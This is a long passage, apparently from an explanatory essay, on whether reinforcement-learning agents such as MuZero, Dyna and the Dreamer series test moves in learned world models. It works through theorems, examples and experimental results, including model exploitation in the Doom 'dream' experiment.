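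The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This last assumption excludes mistakes the agent can't recover from. Goals are sequences of steps such as "reach the kitchen at some point, then switch on the dishwasher", and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

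The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it works or how anyone trained it, only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have. This is a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. The theorem then states that the policy alone determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

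√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals, or succeed more often, must have better models. However, an agent can meet the bound and still have a large relative error in its estimate of a rare transition's probability.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot falls on a wet ramp 30% of the time and can always get up again. An experimenter asks it to cross the ramp 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, falling at most *r* times or falling more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first move, so that move alone shows which one the robot has chosen. The robot should choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 10 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 60. A perfect agent switches at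 *r* = 30, the median number of falls, from which the experimenter can infer the 30% chance of falling. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

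Short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern only the next state, are an exception. To act optimally, such an agent has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. For example, a robot can correctly choose a corridor as safer than a ramp whether it would fall on the ramp 5% of the time or 50%. A second theorem shows that no procedure can extract useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

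### Containing a model without consulting it

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", so their theorem does not show that capable agents plan. The theorem covers every policy that meets the bound, which would include Block's table if it were large enough to give good answers for all the goals. The experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from that table too. Similarly, someone could reconstruct much about the tides from a printed list of the hours when a harbour is safe to enter, but a captain can follow the list without predicting anything. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues use also does not try to recover the model the agent uses to produce its actions, if it has one.

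The gap is clear in a follow-up by Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. In his proof, an optimal agent can pursue these either-or goals by acting at random after its first action. Its only "reasoning" is in choosing that first action, when it must judge which alternative is more likely. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a similar result for partly hidden worlds that return to a starting point.

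The argument depends heavily on the agent being general. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially, though he needs only a set that grows exponentially. An agent with one goal reveals far less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards and an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment, an optimal policy conveys exactly *n* log *m* bits, where *n* now means the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities.

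Real agents lie somewhere between the two. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to know its whole world, and that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't matter to their tasks. It proposes certifying only the parts of the model that a given task needs. This fits deployed systems better, but it still doesn't show how an agent uses what it knows.

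Other researchers try to infer an agent's internal structure from its behaviour. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* examines when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* gives a partial answer for policies that are finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Automata that perform robustly beyond a certain bound must share a structural feature. This feature does not establish that an agent tests its options, though the approach could in principle narrow down the internal structure of robust agents.

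### Five tests for an internal trial

Neither good performance nor a recoverable model is enough to show that an agent tests its options, so researchers need evidence about how it chooses. Five kinds of test provide some evidence. Two require only control over the agent's circumstances, and the other three require access to its internal activity.

In the change test, experimenters alter a reward or a path, let the agent learn of the change, and record its first choice before it can practise. Russek and colleagues stress that planners and model-free learners differ here in kind rather than in speed, because a planner can adjust without retraining and a model-free learner can't. Success on a changed reward rules out a plain habit table, and success on a changed path also rules out a fixed successor representation. Success doesn't show when the agent evaluated its options, because it may have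 done so earlier, during replay. A trained network may also pass by using a learned response if its training included thousands of mazes with blocked doors. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent can test its options carefully against an outdated model.

In the thinking-time test, the agent faces the same situation with more or less computation before it acts, and gets no new training or information. If more computation improves its choices, the agent may be comparing options, but it could also be reading the camera image more clearly or, in the case of Block's machine, getting through more of its tape. If its choices don't improve, the problem may have been too easy, or its training may never have rewarded it for using the extra time.

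The readout test checks whether the agent's internal activity contains information about its future steps. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the network, to predict where the agent will be several moves later. The recordings of rats' place cells sweeping ahead at a junction were a test of this sort. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but a habit-driven agent's next moves also follow from its present state, so the probe may be computing them itself. Richens and colleagues mention that it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. Training the same probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network, gives a baseline. Even a probe that beats the baseline may detect only the path the agent is about to take and none of the alternatives.

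In an intervention test, researchers change an agent's representation of the future and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They have done this with networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. If researchers write "the left door is locked" into a network's activity and the agent takes the detour, the representation influences the choice. The prediction has to be specific, since almost any damage to a network changes what it does. The choice of what to change also matters, because if they write in "turn left in two moves" and the agent turns left, they may only have found a delayed motor command.

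Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using interventions as proof of a world model. Expecting sensible behaviour after an intervention assumes that the agent already has a causal model, which risks circular reasoning. The objection is weaker when researchers have found a representation by other means and are testing whether the agent uses it. They can then test whether the agent takes a sensible detour instead of assuming that it will.

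In the rejection test, researchers look for all parts of an internal trial in a single decision. They must find an option in the agent's activity, find a low score attached to it, and see the agent drop it. For the robot at the foot of the wet ramp, they would need to find the ramp scored at −21 and the corridor at 6. A written rejection in a chain of thought isn't enough, so the researchers have to intervene here too. If they raise the ramp's score to 10 and change nothing else, the robot should take the ramp. A robot with a stored entry for wet ramps would also do this. To rule out that explanation, they would also have to change the forecast from "falls half the time" to "arrives safely" and see whether the score rises from −21 to 8.

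## Is a model that predicts only rewards and values enough to test a move?

Most of what the rejection test requires is easy to find in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, because engineers wrote the procedure that lists moves, scores them and picks one. It is less clear whether the scores come from predicting what would happen. MuZero's world model predicts how many points a move will earn and how good the resulting situation will be, but not what the board or screen will look like.

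*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. Both programs search through future moves, but AlphaZero used the rules of the game as a perfect simulator, while MuZero has to learn from play what its moves lead to. MuZero is given the legal moves for the current position, but not for the future positions it searches. It still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and it set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

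### Three networks and what they learn from

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The representation network *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state, *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ). The observations are the last eight positions in Go, or the last 32 screens and actions in an Atari game.
- The dynamics network *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a reward and the next hidden state: *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
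- The prediction network *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: *p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ). Researchers call this policy the prior, because it gives the probability of each move before any search.

To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of a past game. The representation network encodes the situation at the start, and the dynamics network then receives the next five moves of that game, one after another, without seeing any of the new positions. At the start and after each move, the program compares its predictions with what it recorded at that point in the game. The total error, or loss, is

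Σₖ [ ℓʳ(*u*ₜ₊ₖ, *r*ᵏ) + ℓᵛ(*z*ₜ₊ₖ, *v*ᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π ₜ₊ₖ, *p*ᵏ) ] + *c*‖θ‖², with *k* running from 0 to 5.

Here *u* is the reward the agent received, and *z* is the final result in board games or, in Atari games, the rewards from the next ten steps plus an estimate of all later rewards. The policy target π comes from the tree search the program ran at that point. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

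No term in the loss compares a hidden state with a real position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transitions have no training target of their own. Training corrects a bad transition only because it leads to bad predictions of reward, value and policy a few steps later. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

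### Eight simulations by hand

Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search from the current hidden state, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows explored moves until it reaches an unexplored one. It then calls the dynamics and prediction networks once to add the new situation to the tree. Finally, it uses the predicted value and any rewards along the path to update the average result of every move on that path.

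At each situation in the tree, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score on a formula called PUCT:

*Q*(*a*) + *P*(*a*) × √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)) × *C*.

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of the move so far, *P*(*a*) is its prior, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and Σ*N* is the total for all moves from that situation. The factor *C* is 1.25 + ln((Σ*N* + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in a short search. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

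Suppose a chess program can take a pawn with its knight or retreat the knight. The prior gives 0.7 to taking and 0.3 to retreating. Values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and an untried move has a *Q* of 0. In the first simulation both scores are 0, so the program breaks the tie by choosing the move with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Score for taking | Score for retreating | Move tried | Value found | Its average so far |
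|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | take | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.38 | take | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | take | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | retreat | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.08 | retreat | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.93 | retreat | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.88 | retreat | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | retreat | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Taking the pawn looks good at first, with a value of 0.60. In the second and third simulations, the opponent's replies trap the knight, and the average value falls to 0.25. In the fourth, the bonus for retreating is large enough that the search tries it, and it turns out better.

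MuZero chooses its move by the number of visits, not by the average result. Taking the pawn has three visits and retreating has five, so if MuZero samples in proportion to visits, it retreats with a probability of 62.5%. In the last quarter of training on Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the counts to the fourth power before sampling, which here would give 625 to 81, or 89% for retreating. A longer search also gives a larger share of the visits to the move with the higher average. If the averages stayed at 0.25 and 0.65 for 800 simulations, taking the pawn would have about 60 visits.

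The visit shares are also the target π in the loss, so training on this position moves the prior for taking from 70% towards 37.5%. Like the robot that practises overnight, the program learns from its internal trials, so the next time a similar position comes up, it gives retreating a higher probability before it searches.

### When two different worlds count as one

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a model can leave out parts of the world without harming the agent's plans. They start from the Bellman update, which forecasts one step ahead. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the update is

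*T*_π *v*(*s*) = the average of *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S′*),

where the policy picks the action *A*, the environment or the model produces the next state *S′*, and γ discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models qualify. If the sets contain all of them, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

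Imagine two buildings, each with a left and a right door. One has plain white walls, and its left door always opens onto a room with 6 coins. The other has coloured patterns flashing across its walls, and its left door opens onto a room with 12 coins half the time and an empty room the other half. The right door leads to 4 coins in both buildings. A visitor takes any coins in the room and leaves. With no discount, the update for going left is 6 in the white building and 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 in the flashing one. The update for going right is 4 in both. A model that contains only "left, 6; right, 4" therefore works equally well for either building.

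This model is enough to choose the door with the higher average, but it can't predict how often a visitor leaves with nothing. The two buildings would count as different only if the set of functions included one that doesn't forecast coins, such as a function that is 1 for an empty room and 0 otherwise. That function's update for going left is 0 in the white building and 0.5 in the flashing one. MuZero's original dynamics network can't represent the random door as random anyway, because it returns a single next state for each move.

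A follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), *Proper Value Equivalence*, required only that the model give the right value for each policy in the set. Even when the set contains every policy, many different models can qualify, and they can assign any behaviour to irrelevant features such as the flashing walls. An agent that plans perfectly in any of these models still finds a policy that is optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper limit on its error by this standard.

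In principle, predicting rewards and values is enough to test moves, but this is guaranteed only if the model is right about every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. If that requirement leaves out even one policy, the model may give it the wrong value, and planning in the model could miss it even if it is the only optimal policy. A real agent learns from the few policies it has followed.

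### How accurate is the model away from the agent's habits?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They gave each agent's model a sequence of actions, added up the rewards it predicted, and compared the total with the one the real environment would have given. When the actions followed the agent's own policy, short forecasts were almost exact, but the error grew with forecast length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

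The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. When He and colleagues ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose them, they found larger errors for the less likely sequences in all three tasks. They also used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later, and the errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. If a model doesn't predict that a better policy is better, the agent can't find that policy by searching the model for longer.

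A direct test of this replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all moves, and the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the outcome depended on the model alone. This unguided search worked to some degree in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. With the prior restored, search improved on the prior's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than search with the true environment did, and brought no improvement in Breakout. In the pole task, the model also made smaller forecast errors on the simulated sequences when the prior guided the search. MuZero's prior, like AlphaZero's, saves time by directing the search to promising moves, but it also keeps the search close to the moves the agent usually makes, where the model is more reliable.

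These are small tasks, and results from Go suggest that a learned model can be accurate over a much wider range. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. It played as well as a search that used the true rules. Such a long search presumably examines many lines that the program would rarely play, so the model must have been accurate beyond the moves the program usually chooses. In Atari games, by contrast, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

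### Does search help during training or at the moment of play?

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of MuZero. They tested the resulting versions on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated bodies. The scores below are medians, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the full program 100%.

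| Where the agent uses the full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both during training, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| For both during training, and in the final test | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training. In the final test, it made only a small difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that in Atari games the trained network played well from its prior alone, and they suggested that the prior had absorbed the benefits of search.

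The internal trials still helped during training. An agent that searches to choose its moves during training tests each move before making it. Its later habits are good partly because these tests gave it better games and better targets to learn from. But an observer who sees only the finished agent playing an Atari game may be watching it act from habit rather than test its moves.

The search also doesn't have to be deep. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still reached reasonable performance in Sokoban and Go. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned an effective policy with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions even once.

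More recent work mostly agrees about training. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model as the prior for a tree search in a learned world model. Its developers tested the agent without search in text adventure games and concluded that search was indispensable. They credit it with better policy targets and more stable learning when rewards are rare.

A trained agent may also gain little from search because its value estimates are poor. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, 25 or more simulations per move raised the median score by only about two percentage points. Correct transitions are of limited use if the agent misjudges the situations they lead to. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from one task, in which a simulated humanoid scored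 about 4,400 with two value networks, 7,400 with five and 10,500 with twenty. A simulated cheetah showed no such pattern.

### New levels and new goals

If a world model lets an agent test moves it has never made, the model should help most in places the agent has never been. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. A model-free agent scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a value-equivalent model but never planned with it. MuZero, which does plan with its model, scored 0.50. Almost two thirds of MuZero's advantage over the model-free agent therefore came from what the network learned while building the model, and the rest came from planning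 with it.

Predicting more than rewards and values raised the score further. MuZero scored 0.57 when Anand and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct the image on the screen, and 0.64 when they trained it to predict its own future hidden states instead. They also tried to recover images from the ordinary MuZero's hidden states. In the game Chaser, these states held the character's exact position at the current moment but not five steps ahead, while the version trained to reconstruct images kept track of it. Unlike the flashing walls, the character's position matters for the score, so MuZero had failed to learn something it needed, probably because rewards alone gave it too little information.

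MuZero handled new goals less well than new levels. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% at new ones. A similar model-free agent succeeded in 85.2% and 6.8%, respectively. Anand and colleagues suggest that a value-equivalent model may over-represent what mattered in the old tasks, though the agent also had to discover what the new task rewarded.

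The rats in the devaluation experiments could adjust when the pellets lost their value because they knew which food the lever delivered. A model that had stored only "lever, 10 points" would have had no record of the food whose value had changed. The main drawback of predicting only rewards and values is that the predictions are tied to the goal for which the agent learned them.

### Which moves can MuZero reject?

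In the chess example, the candidate is a move that the program gives to its dynamics network without playing it. The evaluation is the average *Q*, and the choice depends on it. If the opponent's replies had been valued at 0.60 instead of 0.10 and 0.05, the program would have favoured taking the pawn. This dependence is written into the search procedure, so it can be established without intervening on a network.

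It is more doubtful whether MuZero predicts an outcome, because it never represents a trapped knight in a form that anyone could recognise. After a single step, its forecast is hardly different from a stored score for the move. The 0.60 in the first simulation is a forecast of this kind. Hamrick and colleagues similarly compare their one-step version to an agent that has simply learned a value for each action. From the second simulation on, however, the program combines its prediction for the capture with a prediction for the reply, and the result changes its evaluation of the capture. This is a prediction of consequences, which is all an internal trial requires, even though it consists of hidden states and numbers.

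A MuZero that plays from its prior alone runs no such trial. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), which describes the same kind of search, says that the network gives a quick estimate of which actions look promising but "never actually checks". A MuZero used this way would meet only Dennett's weak standard.

Even with search, the program doesn't test all moves equally. Suppose the chess position also allows a queen sacrifice that wins the game, but the prior gives it a probability of 0.001. After 800 simulations its bonus is still only about 0.04, far below the 0.65 for retreating, so the search never tries the sacrifice and hasn't refuted it. Some newer agents have this limit by design. The planner in *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) considers only a fixed number of the most likely actions, although it can override the prior's ranking among them if the predicted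 rewards justify it.

Forcing the search to look at every move doesn't solve the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that explores all moves evenly, performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. The value network had learned from games in which the agent rarely made some of those moves, and its estimates for them were apparently so poor that the agent often chose bad moves.

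MuZero can therefore reject a bad move that its prior favors, and playing such a move is the kind of mistake an internal trial most needs to prevent. It is much worse at judging unfamiliar moves, good or bad. During training, MuZero adds random noise to its prior so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. If it then plays the queen sacrifice, the result of the game can correct the model's estimate.

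## Does an agent trained in imagination still imagine when it acts?

MuZero can search its model before each move, though it often plays well without searching. Many other agents never search before acting and use their world model only for training, like the robot that simulated wet crossings overnight. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, works this way.

### Dyna mixes real and simulated steps

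In Dyna, the agent repeatedly takes a state, picks an action, and gets the next state and reward from either the world or its model. It updates its values and policy the same way in both cases, and after a real step it also updates the model.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real step in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward only at the goal. The agent without simulated steps learned one more move per trip, so halfway through its second trip it knew only the last move before the goal. At the same point, the agent with 100 simulated steps had worked out directions for a large part of the maze. By its fourth trip, it generally took the shortest path.

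The Dyna agent doesn't plan a route when it moves. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as "fully reactive in the sense that no planning intervenes between perception and action".

In one experiment, Sutton let the agents learn the maze for 1,000 steps, then blocked the short path and opened a longer one elsewhere. His first version of Dyna received almost no reward in the next 2,000 steps, while two versions with a different learning rule found the detour after about 800. Some delay was unavoidable because the agents had to find the new opening by exploring.

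In another experiment he opened a shortcut and left the old path as it was. The only version of the agent that found the shortcut added a bonus to the simulated reward of each action, and the bonus grew with the time since the agent had last tried that action in the real environment. The other versions had no reason to look, like the robot that never learns that someone has coated its ramp with rubber. However, an agent that keeps checking old assumptions collects slightly less reward while nothing has changed.

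### An agent that learned to cheat in its dream

Sutton's mazes were small enough to represent in tables. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) introduced the first agent to practise successfully at scale in a compressed model learned from images. One of their tests used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

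Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained a vision network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They then trained a memory network to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the player's action and what had happened so far. The two networks had about six million adjustable weights in total, while the controller, which chose the actions, had 1,088. An evolutionary algorithm varied the controller's weights and kept the controllers that survived longest in the memory network's predictions, without playing the real game.

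In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing during some runs, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. This is model exploitation, in which an agent chooses actions that score well only because its world model is wrong about them.

An agent can exploit a model's errors even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose 20 routes through a building are each worth 6 points, and a robot's model scores 19 of them correctly but gives the last one 10. The model's average error is only 0.2 points, but a robot that picks the highest-scoring route will always pick the overrated one, where the error is 4 points. A more thorough search makes this worse because it is more likely to find that route. In the Doom agent's case, Ha and Schmidhuber point out that a policy that exploits the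 model's errors usually leads to situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model has little data to support its predictions.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The memory network gives probabilities for a range of possible next frames, and the program draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how much these draws vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

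| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the sampling never produced a future with a fireball in it. Controllers trained there learned nothing about dodging and did slightly worse in the real game than random play. At 1.15, tricks that relied on an exact sequence of predictions presumably stopped working, so the controller had to learn to dodge. It comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. At 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that the controller learned less.

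Randomness made the dream harder than the real game without making the model more accurate, so a strategy that worked in the dream had some margin for error. The right amount of randomness became clear only in the real game. Judged by dream scores alone, 0.10 was the best setting and 1.15 one of the worst. A developer who could not try the real game would have had no safe way to choose between them.

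### How small errors grow

A model that predicts many steps ahead has to feed its own predictions back in as input, so an error at one step affects all later ones. Suppose a robot's model misplaces it by 1 cm at each step, and any error it already has grows by 10% per step, because a robot that is slightly off line drifts further off. After *n* steps the error in centimetres is

*e*ₙ = (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

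This gives an error of 1 cm after one step, 6 cm after five, 36 cm after 16 and more than 11 metres after 50. If the errors merely added up, the error after 50 steps would be 50 cm.

The usual defence is to keep simulated runs short and start each one from a state the agent has really visited. This limits how far the predictions can drift, but the agent then depends more on its value estimate for the last simulated state, and that estimate may be wrong too.

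The problem persists in recent video models. *Context Compaction for World Models* (October 2026) describes tests in which an observer moved between rooms for 512 steps. The program stored the true picture of each room on the first visit, and the world model had to predict the room from the stored record on later visits. Models whose lower layers attend only to recent frames lost nearly all their ability to retrieve earlier rooms once the record included their own predictions, so their longer memory helped only an agent that did not imagine.

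### How Dreamer practises

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, a series of agents that practise in short imagined runs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. All its networks learn while the agent plays, from a growing store of recorded experience.

The agent first learns the latent dynamics, the rules by which its compressed description of the world changes. An encoder turns each observation into a compact code *z*, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary *h* of earlier codes and actions. A dynamics predictor uses *h* alone, without the new observation, to predict the next code. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the code the encoder produces from that observation. Other networks use *h* and *z* to predict the reward and whether the episode continues,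 and to reconstruct the observation. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on this reconstruction, which MuZero does not use.

Dreamer then imagines trajectories, each starting from a recorded state. Its policy, called the actor, picks an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward without any new observation. This repeats for up to 16 steps.

The critic learns to forecast the total reward from each imagined state. Its target is the λ-return, which the program works out backwards from the end of the run:

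*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*c*ₜ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁].

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward on reaching the state at step *t*, and *v*ₜ is the critic's value for that state. The flag *c*ₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The discount γ is 0.997. At the last step, the return is the critic's value. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the imagined future counts relative to the critic's estimate.

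Suppose the delivery robot's critic knows only dry ramps. It values the foot of the ramp at 8 points, and the halfway point at 9, because by then one minute of travel is already paid for. In an imagined run on a wet morning, the first minute costs 1 point and the second ends in a fall worth −49. With γ set to 1 and λ to 0.9, the return for the second step is −49, and the return for the first is

−1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−49) = −44.2.

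With λ at 0, the fall would not have counted yet, and the return would have been −1 + 9 = 8. The critic now lowers its forecast for a wet ramp. The actor becomes less likely to drive up, because −44.2 is far below the 8 points the critic had forecast. When an imagined action turns out better than forecast, the actor becomes more likely to choose it. A small bonus for variety keeps the actor from settling on one action too early.

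With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a staged curriculum, though Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break.

### Diamonds without practice in the game

DreamerV3 keeps playing the real game while it trains. If its policy comes to depend on an error in the model, later games can expose the error, and the model can learn from them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 without this safeguard. It learned Minecraft entirely from recordings and did not play the game until they tested it. They argue that robots often need to learn this way because practising in the real world with a half-trained robot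 is slow and can be unsafe.

The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with every mouse movement and key press. OpenAI had collected them for VPT, its own Minecraft agent. The world model has two billion parameters, of which 400 million compress the video frames and 1.6 billion predict how the compressed frames will change. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the video from earlier frames and actions.
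2. Hafner and colleagues added a policy that copied the contractors' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and a network that predicted when a task had succeeded.
3. In imagination training, the policy acted inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. It became more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had forecast, and less likely to repeat the others.

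Several precautions guarded against model exploitation and growing errors. In the third stage, the policy was penalised for straying from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, which kept it close to behaviour the world model had seen. The imitation policy learned from clips in which a task succeeded, but the world model learned only from a random sample of play, because training it on successes alone would have made its predictions too optimistic. When generating video, the program added slight noise to the earlier frames to make the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

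Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 games of 60 minutes each. Every game began in a new random world with an empty inventory. To get a diamond, a player has to make progressively better tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item.

| Item | VPT, best version without practice in the game | Dreamer 4 before imagination training | Dreamer 4 |
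|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

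Imagination training added nothing for the early items, which the imitation policy already obtained almost every time. It helped more as the items got harder. It also cut the time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamonds attracted the most attention, but the 0.7% success rate represents only seven games. If the two versions were equally good at finding diamonds, the chance that all seven successes would come from the fully trained one would be about 1 in 128. The fully trained version obtained an iron pickaxe in about 120 more games than the imitation policy, which is much firmer evidence that imagination training improved play in the actual game.

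Building the world model also helped. A policy that copied the contractors without a world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, and one built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, did so in 11.2%. A policy that copied them using the world model did so in 16.9%, before any imagined practice. Building a world model also helped MuZero on new game levels.

Dreamer 4's lead over VPT is harder to interpret. VPT learned from 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4, but it received no instructions. Dreamer 4 received an ordered list of 25 subtasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds. Without task instructions, the imitation version of Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games, so much of the lead came from telling the agent what to do next. VPT eventually reached diamonds too, after 194,000 hours of practice in the real game.

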